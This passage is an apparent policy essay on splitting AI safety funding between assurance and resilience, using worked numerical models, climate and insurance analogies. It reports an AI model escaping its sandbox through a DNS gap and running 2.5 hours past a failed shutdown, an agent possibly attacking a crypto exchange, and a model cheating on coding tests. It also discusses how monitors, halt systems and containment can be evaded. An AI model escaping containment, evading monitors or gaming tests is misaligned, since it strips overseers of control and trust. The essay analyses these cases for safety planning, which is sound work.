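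They argue that private standards are not enough, because somebody must license the private regulators and a group of companies can't legally force a reckless competitor to comply. In a July summary of the essay, Bullock (2026) added that people who want strict rules immediately should still prefer this approach to the status quo. A reader of the summary replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

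Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if it becomes clear that they need to. This is the light default, and with the worked example's numbers it requires a signal with a probability above 0.81. A legislator who fears a one-try world could keep almost all of their measures but reverse the default, with a law that requires outside approval of the most capable models from a certain date unless an agency has found by then that it is unnecessary. This would give up some of the proposal's political appeal, which rests largely on its promise not to burden innovation.

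### Using the time before a capability spreads

For misuse by people, the useful window is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

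Controls on large computing clusters can slow the most advanced developers, but they can't permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals. Toner compares this with a world where nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

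Toner would use the buffer to prepare. Governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, and get new defensive tools into widely used software before attackers have the same abilities. They could also plan how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against engineered pathogens, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner describes these ideas as sketches from a non-expert.

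Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, as they do when they keep their newest models private, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and a new hacking ability normally spreads 8 months after it first appears. Delaying its spread by 4 months would still leave the hospitals 6 months short. If a forecast also let them start 6 months before the ability appeared, they would finish just in time.

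The shorter the buffer between an AI capability first appearing and becoming widely available, the more forecasting matters. Kapoor and Narayanan think that a rival state can match the best models within months, and nobody can train a security workforce or develop a new vaccine that quickly. Some companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner judged that these trials had shown that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun.

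Toner doesn't claim that this will always work. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats at once. Toner limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The buffer is therefore mainly a way to use time well in a world where we get many tries.

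### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The ability to pause training is another kind of option, and OpenAI used it in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, a model in training was working on a search task and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the model used this gap to send queries to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

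OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to the company's explanation in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it, but detection was of limited use while nothing stopped the model.

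OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had its testers attack the system again. Training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with the models cut off from the live internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI had put parts of this option in place earlier. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped the riskiest work and decided case by case what could safely resume. It moved safety research into more secure environments first, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". As a result, by September it had monitors in place, explicit assumptions to check, and recent practice in stopping its own work.

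The episode also shows how incomplete such preparations can be. The August controls were supposed to stop a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet, but a month later a model found such a path. Kahn notes that the full extent of the September failures is unclear. Transluce, one of the groups that assess OpenAI's models, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

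*Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) linked the failed shutdown to the halt system that OpenAI introduced in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research task in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. This is a cautious default like the one in the worked example, because work continues only while the system that can stop it is running.

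The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model. In September the monitors needed up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, and OpenAI's August rules gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both figures still held, a model could keep acting for about 45 minutes, and the halt would be just over 1% of that time. OpenAI would now gain more by deciding faster than by halting the model faster, though stopping work at every alert would also interrupt a lot of harmless research.

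### How options fail

The worked example assumes that heavy assurance works just as well when started at the deadline, but late work may not be ready. With q at 0.6, preparing saves 2.2 on average. If late assurance has an 8% chance of missing the critical try, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.08 × 90, or about 2.2, which cancels the saving. Allocators should therefore start the slowest parts now, such as hiring experts and developing tests, even if they postpone the restrictions.

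An option is also worth little if nobody will use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, but Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down because its own safeguards were sound. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but the two companies had similar power to stop and used it differently, partly because each decided for itself whether it needed to.

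Governments may hesitate too. Suppose a law requires heavy assurance if no signal has come by the deadline, but there is only a 50% chance that the government will enforce it. The probability of a signal above which preparing is worthwhile then rises from 0.29 to 0.71. Politics can also weaken the agency that has to decide. Another reader of Bullock's summary pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the US technology industry. The reader argued that this makes it hard to keep the expert staff the strategy requires.

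Some options disappear before anyone needs them. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, its developer can no longer protect anyone by delaying release. The Biden administration's reporting rule ended when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have taken away the states' options without creating any federal ones. Congress would probably have struggled to reverse the ban, since it enacted only 27 bills in 2023.

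Finally, a means of correcting errors can also introduce them. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had foreseen problems of this general kind and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery better. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive an update to fix the mistake. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

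Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to show that a distant probe with a channel for repairs is still harder to fix than a car that a mechanic can walk over to. He compares the channel to an aircraft's wings, which hold up the aircraft's weight without removing it. The radio link was worth building, because without it the engineers could have done nothing about the battery. But they relied on it as if it were separate from the system they were repairing, even though an error in one part of the software could disable both.

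Halt systems for AI could have the same weakness. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If models write or maintain the software that stops them, one flaw could affect both the system and its off-switch. Control Room's cautious default protects against a crash but might not protect against a fault that leaves it appearing to work. The September failure shows that a shutdown can appear to work even when it exists only on paper. Regular drills would help, especially if people outside the team chose when to stop a model and checked independently that it had stopped.

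### Acting before the critical try

In a one-try world, preparedness can prevent the irreversible failure only if there is time for the signal, the decision and the response before the critical try. Suppose a warning comes nine months before that try. If a legislature needs four months to pass a law and developers then need six months for the assurance work, the developers finish a month too late. If the legislature had already authorised an agency to act, and the agency could decide in two weeks, the developers would finish with about two and a half months to spare.

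Preparations that seem equally prudent can differ on the same test. A trained inspector with access to unreleased models can help before the critical try. A plan to restore hospital records can't reverse an AI takeover, though it may save many lives after a lesser failure. Defences can pass if they are in place early and stop any AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because they then postpone the critical try.

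Triggers also have to come early. Carlsmith warns that people may not notice when an AI first becomes able to disempower them, so a rule triggered by serious harm would take effect too late. The trigger could instead be a measured ability, such as breaking out of a secure test environment, or the failure of an assumption in a safety case. Such triggers will sometimes stop harmless systems. In September OpenAI acted on a failed assumption before anyone had reported serious harm from the escape. It could tolerate a delay of two and a half hours because the model was only sending questions to a chatbot.

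## Checking whether assurance and resilience help or hinder each other

Assurance work and resilience work can each change the value of the other. A laboratory that tests how well its new model can hack may discover weaknesses that hospitals can fix before anyone exploits them. But if the results alarm the laboratory, it may withhold the model from everyone, including the people who defend those hospitals. An allocator who values each grant separately will miss both effects.

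Two kinds of work are complements if doing more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if doing so makes the other less valuable. Even when they are complements, one can crowd out the other by taking money, attention, access or political will that the other needs.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three successive defences that must all fail before a danger can kill everyone. The first is prevention, which stops catastrophes from starting. The second is response, which keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. The third is people's ability to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Assurance is a form of prevention, while response and survival both belong to resilience.

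The probability of extinction is then a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. For AI, e could also include the chance that people survive but never regain control.

Suppose c is 0.5, g is 0.2 and e is 0.1, so p is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers p to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money. Absolute changes are a poor guide, because lowering c by 0.05 reduces p by only 0.1 percentage points, while lowering e by 0.05 reduces it by 0.5 points.

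Now suppose that c is only 0.1 but g and e are both 1. This danger is a fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe, but p is 10%, ten times as high as before. This is a one-try world, because any catastrophe is irreversible. Only prevention helps unless somebody finds a way to lower g or e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. People might deflect it, or secure enough food to survive the aftermath, but they could probably do little to keep the impact from becoming a global catastrophe.

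The paper also considers an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. The paper calls this an "agency risk" because the AI would be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans. It could search for the submarine crews and isolated communities that a pandemic might miss. This is a reason to expect e to be close to 1 for an AI takeover. However, a high g partly reflects how weak people's defences are, so building strong defences in time might turn a one-try world into a many-try world.

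Misuse by people can have the opposite pattern. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor consider an attacker who uses AI to write a convincing email to a company's employee. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so safeguards inside it will either block honest users or miss the attacker. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can still stop the attack. Halving c is hard here, and halving g is much easier.

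How widely a funder should spread its money also depends on how quickly each layer becomes more expensive to improve. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $10 million, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. With $30 million, a funder facing the first danger could halve one factor twice, lowering p from 1% to 0.25%, or halve all three once, lowering it to 0.125%. Against the second danger, spreading the money would lower p from 10% to 5%, but spending it all on prevention would lower it to 2.5%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover every layer that has a decent chance of stopping the danger. A small funder may run out of money before its first choice stops being the best one.

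### What the product does and does not imply

When p is a product, the layers are always substitutes in the sense that success in one lowers the absolute benefit of work on the others. Halving c in the first example lowers p by 0.5 points. If somebody else has already halved g, halving c lowers p by only 0.25 points.

But halving c still removes half of the remaining risk. Someone dividing a fixed budget between prevention and survival should therefore make the same choice whether or not others have improved response. The smaller absolute benefit matters when a funder compares AI safety with another cause, such as malaria prevention, because safety work now has less risk left to remove.

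The formula is also easy to misuse when nobody knows which world we are in. Suppose an allocator assigns a 70% probability to the first danger, where we get many tries, and 30% to the second, where we get only one. The overall risk is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10%, or 3.7%. Halving c in both worlds would reduce that risk by 1.85 percentage points, while halving g in the many-try world would reduce it by only 0.35.

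An allocator who averaged each factor before multiplying would get 0.38 × 0.44 × 0.37, or 6.2%, and would think that halving g removes 3.1 points, about nine times the true figure. The averages describe a world where response works moderately well against every failure, and neither of the possible worlds is like that. (These figures count only extinction, so they give no credit to response work for the lives it saves in lesser disasters.)

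Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between the layers, though they give an example of one. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment, making the disease harder to survive, but they might also hinder terrorists. When such effects are large, a funder can't halve one factor and assume the others will stay the same.

### How each kind of work can improve the other

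Failures after release can show developers what their tests missed. OpenAI could turn its long-running model's failures into new tests only because it had noticed them and reconstructed what happened. Detection and incident reporting therefore improve assurance for the next system as well as limiting the harm from the current one.

The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman based a strategy on this connection in 2025. His *Putting up Bumpers* compares developers to a child bowling for the first time. The child will probably miss the pins, but barriers along the gutters can bounce the ball back on course. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work, so he wants developers to get very good at noticing when one has failed.

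The developer trains a model and repeatedly examines it with several largely independent methods, such as looking inside the model for signs of its goals and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If something looks wrong, the developer finds the likely cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. It releases the model once the warning signs have stopped, but keeps monitoring it and repeats the process if new ones appear. Bowman also wants developers to share what they learn with other companies and governments. As an early and limited example of the process, he says tests on unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed it cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting its training.

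Repeating the process can weaken it, because each round favours models that pass the tests, including misaligned ones that the tests can't catch. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods might repeat it thousands of times without much harm, but that a developer with only two or three methods could fail after a few rounds.

The number of alignment tests affects how far a developer can trust a model that passes them all. Suppose each test catches half of all misaligned models, independently of the others, and never flags an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes six tests has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned, and a model that passes two has a 20% chance. If nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, those chances rise to 12% and 69%. A developer whose first several models all fail should suspect that most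 of its attempts produce misaligned models, and put less trust in the next one that passes.

The tests may also share a blind spot, which would make even the 12% too low. Bowman recommends building misaligned models and trying to get them past every method at once. A model that gets through reveals a weakness, but catching a model is only indirect evidence of safety, because models could be misaligned in so many other ways.

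The plan covers AI of roughly human ability. Bowman expects its assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman, and hopes that developers will by then have trustworthy AI to help with the research. He also accepts that the plan largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, which a safety case is supposed to provide. Under the plan, assurance therefore depends on catching and correcting mistakes, including some after release, and this works only if the mistakes are found before a critical try.

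Assurance can help resilience in return. When a test shows that a model can attack a certain kind of software, defenders learn what to repair first and gain more of the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. The two kinds of work also need many of the same people. Someone who can measure a model's ability to find flaws in software can use that skill to help defenders find them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google found potential security problems more effectively after adding language models to its tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to expose its flaws.

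Good recovery can protect assurance too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that one disaster can weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at a different airport. Diverted flights had crowded the second airport so badly that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Similarly, if a cyberattack shut down AI testing institutes for six months, developers might release their next systems untested. Restoring those institutes within a week would be resilience work, but it would also lower the chance that the next system causes a catastrophe.

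### Insurance and prevention

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways that people can guard against losses without buying insurance. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) explains that self-protection reduces the probability of a loss and self-insurance reduces its size. Brookings' *Back to the future* applies the distinction to floods, treating a family's move away from the coast as self-protection and building its house on stilts as self-insurance. Assurance resembles self-protection, and resilience resembles self-insurance.

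Ehrlich and Becker's best-known results concern market insurance, meaning policies bought from an insurer. According to the summary in Courbage (2001), *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but, surprisingly, can be a complement to self-protection. Brookings explains the second result by pointing out that someone can pay for prevention and still suffer the loss. Prevention is therefore in one sense a gamble, and an insurance policy makes that gamble easier to accept.

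Nobody can buy insurance that would compensate humanity for losing control of AI, so the relevant comparison is between self-protection and self-insurance. Ehrlich and Yin show that the two are substitutes if the amount of market insurance is held fixed. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of a fire that would cost $100 million. Better wiring would halve that chance, saving $5 million on average. If sprinklers already limit the possible damage to $40 million, the wiring saves only $2 million on average. If the wiring costs $3 million, it is worth buying only if there are no sprinklers.

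The same reasoning applies to AI failures that people can recover from. If a company can restore its records within an hour, it has less reason to delay a useful AI tool for another month of tests. The company may then be sensible to reduce assurance for that tool.

Whether homeowners treat insurance as a substitute for prevention can depend on when they prepare. *Protecting against disaster risks* (2019) surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in New York City who had experienced Hurricane Sandy. Those with flood insurance were more likely to have taken measures well in advance to reduce flood damage. But insurance was a substitute for emergency preparations when a flood was about to arrive. The study concluded that insured people may need financial incentives or regulations to prepare at the last minute. It also found that federal disaster assistance had a crowding-out effect.

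*Insights into the complementarity of natural disaster insurance purchases and risk reduction* reports similar evidence for long-term measures. In a survey of 2,976 people in Paris, those who had adapted their homes to flooding were more likely to have comprehensive insurance that covered natural disasters.

Neither survey shows that buying insurance made anyone more careful, since careful people may both buy insurance and take precautions. Likewise, if the AI developer with the best tests also has the best plan for responding to incidents, that may reflect its managers' attitudes, and forcing a careless competitor to adopt the plan might not improve its tests. The surveys also compare insurance with measures that mostly limit flood damage rather than prevent floods.

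The difference in timing is still a useful warning. A developer could invest in both assurance and resilience for years, then skip a final test because it trusts its monitors and off-switch. The last check before release also causes the most delay, so false security may do the most harm there. A regulator could guard against this by requiring that check however good the developer's response plan is.

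### When separate agencies neglect prevention

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extends Ehrlich and Becker's theory to whole countries. Its example is an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The islanders can also save food in dry years for the next flood. Prevention makes recovery easier to prepare for, because higher dikes leave more dry years in which to save. To have 100 pounds of food ready for a flood, the islanders must save 100 pounds each dry year without dikes, 20 pounds with six-foot dikes, and 10 pounds with fifteen-foot dikes.

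Now suppose one agency builds the dikes and another stores the food. If the food agency can insure the island at a fair price, it will save enough to make people equally well off in wet and dry years. The dike agency then sees no benefit in fewer floods, because it overlooks the saving in stored food, which appears in the other agency's accounts. It therefore builds nothing. Ihori and McGuire conclude that self-insurance will completely displace self-protection unless somebody coordinates them. The published version of the paper, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, attributes the problem to "myopic bureaucracies" and calls it a self-inflicted moral hazard, since the government bears the cost of its own risks.

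A government could make the same mistake with AI. If its cyber agency repairs the damage from every attack, the office that tests AI models may struggle to show what its work achieves. If better tests prevented half of the attacks, the cyber agency would spend less on emergencies, but the testing office would get no credit for the savings. The government could correct this by counting those savings when it sets the testing office's budget.

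Prevention collapses completely only if recovery can make up for the loss. Recovery can't make up for an irreversible failure, so even an agency that ignored every indirect saving would have a reason to prevent one. The economists Cook and Graham identified a related limit in the original theory. Ehrlich and Becker had developed it for goods that people can value properly in a market, and it doesn't cover unique or irreplaceable goods. The insurance analogy is therefore useful for hospital records but much less useful for a critical try.

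### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy is a closer comparison because it involves public budgets, long delays and possibly irreversible damage. Mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions, resembles assurance, while adaptation, such as building sea walls and planting drought-resistant crops, resembles resilience.

People often call mitigation and adaptation complementary when they may only mean that a sensible policy includes both. *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) applies a stricter test: whether people should do more adaptation as well as more mitigation if mitigation becomes cheaper. In the paper's models, they generally should not, because lower emissions leave less damage to adapt to. The two can be complements when the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. For example, a sea wall might be affordable if the sea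 rises slowly but not if it rises fast.

This exception may be common in AI. Assurance, such as better testing, can make a response team more valuable by spacing out serious failures so that the team has time to correct each one before the next.

Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015), in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation*, found that much of the economic literature treats mitigation and adaptation as substitutes, while scientists consider them complementary in policy terms. SEI's *Scoping study modelling the interaction between mitigation and adaptation for decision making* explains why a government shouldn't count on replacing one with the other. Adaptation has limits, some of them physical, and nobody can reliably say how much of it would make up for a given amount of missing mitigation. The corresponding limit for AI is the point at which people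 can no longer take back control, beyond which more spending on backups would not help.

Researchers have also tested whether one kind of work weakens public support for the other. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) showed people a news article about an irrigation technology. Some read that it improved efficiency, some that it reduced emissions, and some that it protected farms from drought. In the first experiment, political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave any reason to think that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation.

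A much larger experiment concerned geoengineering, which includes reflecting sunlight away from the Earth and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many people fear that talking about it will weaken the desire to cut emissions. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* tested this on Facebook with about 340,000 people, measuring whether different messages changed their willingness to support a large environmental charity. The messages mostly had little or no effect, except when they used extreme messengers or framings.

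These results suggest that a funder needn't hide its work on recovery from AI disasters for fear of making the public complacent. But the experiments measured how ordinary people respond to a few messages. They are much weaker evidence about a company's managers, who might use a good recovery plan as a reason to release a product early.

There is better evidence that the two compete for money. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Objective Climate Policies Align Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies*, Carlino, Tavoni and Castelletti (2022) found that rising climate damage can draw money away from cutting emissions and towards adaptation, which puts safe temperature levels out of reach. This conflict arises in models that fix one policy in advance to maximise welfare. It eases when the policy has more than one objective and responds to new information.

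A run of survivable AI disasters could take money from assurance while systems are becoming more dangerous. Preparing for a critical try is easier to postpone than repairing hospitals after an attack, which is urgent and has results that voters can see.

Prevention can dominate too. In climate policy, for example, *Adaptation for a High-Energy Planet* (2016) says adaptation was the "neglected stepchild" for almost a generation. In 2007, four policy experts published a commentary in *Nature* titled "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation", calling for more effort to build societies that could withstand a changing climate (ASU News, *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*).

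Adaptation still receives far less money than it needs. The *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates that developing countries will need $310–365 billion a year by 2035, 12 to 14 times the $26 billion of international public money they received in 2023. Rich countries have agreed to provide at least $300 billion a year for climate action by 2035, but UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* notes that this has to cover both mitigation and adaptation.

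A shortage could mean that governments underfunded both kinds of work, so it doesn't prove that mitigation took the money. But a shared fund makes the two compete, and the taboo shows that people can neglect one kind of work for reasons unrelated to its value. A funder who wants to know whether assurance is crowding out resilience in AI should check whether they draw on the same fund, as well as which field is smaller.

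The climate analogy is weakest where an AI is itself the danger, because an AI, unlike the sea, could look for gaps in the defenses against it. An AI that wanted to escape might learn about both its tests and the plans for containing it, and a single weakness could let it through several layers at once. Adding a layer would then help less than the formula p = c × g × e implies.

### Restrictions that take tools from defenders

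Assurance and resilience conflict most directly over who can use powerful AI. If a developer trains its model to refuse all requests to find flaws in software, misuse becomes harder, but people who maintain power grids and hospital networks also lose the tool. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that determined attackers can train their own systems, so the restriction could strengthen attackers without helping defenders.

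Their broader complaint is that nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, also directs attention away from where attacks happen. A government that has just restricted access to a model may feel less urgency about insecure software. If somebody then leaks the model's weights, the restriction stops working and the software is still insecure.

Some safeguards can give AI systems more power. Narayanan and Kapoor mention proposals to let a chatbot see a user's search history so that it can better judge whether a request is malicious. This would also give the model private data that an attacker could steal. They also object to trusting models to make safety decisions on their own while not trusting users to do the same. If the model is misaligned, a safeguard that depends on its judgment fails too.

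Resilience can also undermine assurance. Publishing a model's weights lets thousands of independent researchers and defenders use it, but the developer can never withdraw it or monitor what people do with it. Carlsmith raises a further risk, that the AI agents defenders rely on will join an attack.

### Which measures help in both worlds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They expect the first three to help whatever the future of AI turns out to be:

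- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to make good decisions, for example by funding research on AI's risks, hiring technical experts in government, requiring developers to be transparent and improving international cooperation.
- Preparing for specific dangers, through early warning systems, defences against known risks, reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
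- Spreading power and access, through competition between developers, open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control. Guarding against a superintelligence requires concentrating control over AI so that somebody can stop it, but when the main threats are criminals, monopolies and abusive governments, control needs to be spread out. They recommend pursuing the fourth group "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course.

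The last two groups overlap. In Narayanan and Kapoor's grouping, the third includes incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and the fourth includes wide availability of AI for defence. A programme that gave every hospital an AI security agent would fall into both. It would help in a many-try world, but in a one-try world it might put agents that people can't fully trust inside thousands of important networks. A simpler tool that scans software and reports flaws to a human would keep much of the benefit with less of that danger.

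"No regret" measures still use resources. A transparency rule may help in both worlds, but if two of a developer's ten safety researchers spend the year writing reports, the rule has reduced its research staff by a fifth. An allocator who funds only measures that help in both worlds can still have a large regret if the same money would have achieved much more elsewhere.

The following table sorts some common measures, assuming people carry them out competently. The entries are judgments and could change with the details of a measure.

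| Measure | In a one-try world | In a many-try world |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Help, if they come before the critical try | Help |
| Outside tests of unreleased models | Help | Help, and warn defenders |
| Repairing widely used software | Helps, if it delays a decisive strategic advantage | Helps |
| Backups and plans for restoring services | Little effect on an irreversible failure | Help |
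| Research on controlling AI far beyond today's | Helps | Little effect for now |
| Open release of the most capable models | Harmful | Helps defenders, researchers and competitors |
| Licences for only a few developers | May help | Harmful, by concentrating power and expertise |
| Training models to refuse all security work | Little effect | Harmful to defenders |

Most of the measures in the table don't conflict. A funder can pay for both outside tests and hospital backups without making either less effective, though the two may compete for money. The hard cases are open releases and strict licensing, each of which helps in one world and does harm in the other.

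### Whether compromise can work

Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise between the two views is "unlikely to work". Measures such as transparency need no compromise because they help either way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining measures protect people against one danger but make the other worse. They make an exception for research funding, where they call compromise healthy. They want more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals use it.

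The middle position often need not combine the harms of both extremes, although their argument assumes that it does. Suppose a developer has a model with strong hacking abilities. Releasing its weights would be worth 4 in a many-try world and −20 in a one-try world, while withholding the model would be worth 0 in both. The developer could instead give vetted defenders supervised access. Suppose this is worth 3 rather than 4 in a many-try world, because it excludes some people who would have used the model well, and −2 in a one-try world.

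With a 30% chance of a one-try world, open release is worth −3.2 on average (0.70 × 4 − 0.30 × 20), and supervised access is worth 1.5 (0.70 × 3 − 0.30 × 2). Supervised access is the best of the three options whenever the chance of a one-try world is between about 5% and 60%. The numbers are invented, but a compromise will do well whenever a small restriction removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit.

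Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that somebody has to choose who counts as a defender. A large bank would probably get access, while a volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on might not. That is a good reason to include such volunteers, to let rejected applicants appeal, and to lower the estimated benefit from 3. But at a 30% chance of a one-try world, supervised access would still be better than withholding the model unless the benefit fell below about 0.9.

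Compromise fails when a measure has to be nearly complete to work. If licensing covers four of the five developers able to build a dangerous system, and the fifth releases its weights, people have accepted more concentrated power without containing the technology. A partial licensing system could then be worse than a complete one or none. The allocator should ask whether half of the measure would deliver roughly half of the protection. Partial supervised access might deliver more than half, but a partial ban on dangerous models might deliver almost nothing.

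Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise a compromise for the fourth group, in which governments spread access now and restrict it later if the evidence changes. That works for some of the measures, since a government can later merge two regulators or stop subsidising a defensive tool. But it can't recall the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so for the most capable models, caution has to come before an open release.

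## Choosing a mix, with a worked example

An allocator who has estimated the odds, the leverage of each kind of work and the costs of error still has to turn them into a budget. People commonly use one of three decision rules for this, and the rules can give very different answers from the same figures:

- Expected loss. Multiply the loss in each world by the probability of that world, add the results, and choose the split with the lowest total.
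- Worst case. Ignore the probabilities and choose the split whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Minimax regret. Ignore the probabilities, work out how far each split falls short of the best possible one in each world, and choose the split whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### A budget of ten units

Suppose an allocator has 10 units to spend and puts x of them into assurance and the rest into resilience. Losses are on a scale where an irreversible catastrophe counts as 100. With invented numbers, the loss to expect in each world is:

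one-try loss = 50 × 2^(−x/5)

many-try loss = 5 × 2^(−x/10 − (10 − x)/2.5)

In the one-try world, the critical try has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe without assurance work. Every 5 units of assurance halve that chance, and resilience does not reduce it. In the many-try world, the loss without any safety work is only 5, and every 2.5 units of resilience halve it. Assurance also helps there, but it takes 10 units to halve the loss, so one unit of resilience reduces the loss as much as four units of assurance.

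| Assurance / resilience | Loss in a one-try world | Loss in a many-try world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 5 / 5 | 25 | 0.88 |
| 10 / 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

An allocator who knew how many tries we get would put all effort into assurance if we had only one and into resilience if we had many.

### Applying the rules

The expected-loss rule needs p, the probability of a one-try world. The exponent in the many-try formula simplifies to 0.3x − 4, so the many-try loss is 0.3125 × 2^(0.3x). The expected loss is then:

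p × 50 × 2^(−0.2x) + (1 − p) × 0.3125 × 2^(0.3x)

Moving a little money into assurance makes the left-hand term smaller and the right-hand term larger. The best split is the one where these two changes cancel out:

0.2 × 50p × 2^(−0.2x) = 0.3 × 0.3125(1 − p) × 2^(0.3x)

Solving for x gives:

x = 2 × log₂(106.7 × p/(1 − p))

If p is 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, and 106.7/9 is about 11.9. The base-2 logarithm of 11.9 is 3.57, so the allocator should spend about 7.1 units on assurance and 2.9 on resilience. If p is 2%, spending on assurance falls to about 2.2 units. If p is 30%, the formula gives 11.0, which exceeds the budget, so the allocator should spend all 10 units on assurance.

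The worst-case rule is simpler to apply. The one-try loss is at least 12.5 and the many-try loss is never more than 2.5, so the one-try world is worse under every split. The allocator therefore minimizes the one-try loss by spending all 10 units on assurance.

Under minimax regret, the allocator chooses the split whose larger regret across the two worlds is smallest. Regret is the gap between a split's result and the best result in that world, which is 12.5 in a one-try world and 0.31 in a many-try world. An even split has a regret of 12.5 in a one-try world (25 − 12.5) and 0.6 in a many-try world. Spending everything on assurance has no regret in a one-try world but 2.2 in a many-try world. The allocator therefore chooses about 9.1 units of assurance, where the two regrets are equal at about 1.7.

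The right-hand column of the next table shows what happens if assurance weakens resilience, for instance because a developer withholds its model from the people who defend hospitals. In this case, the −x/10 in the many-try formula becomes +x/10.
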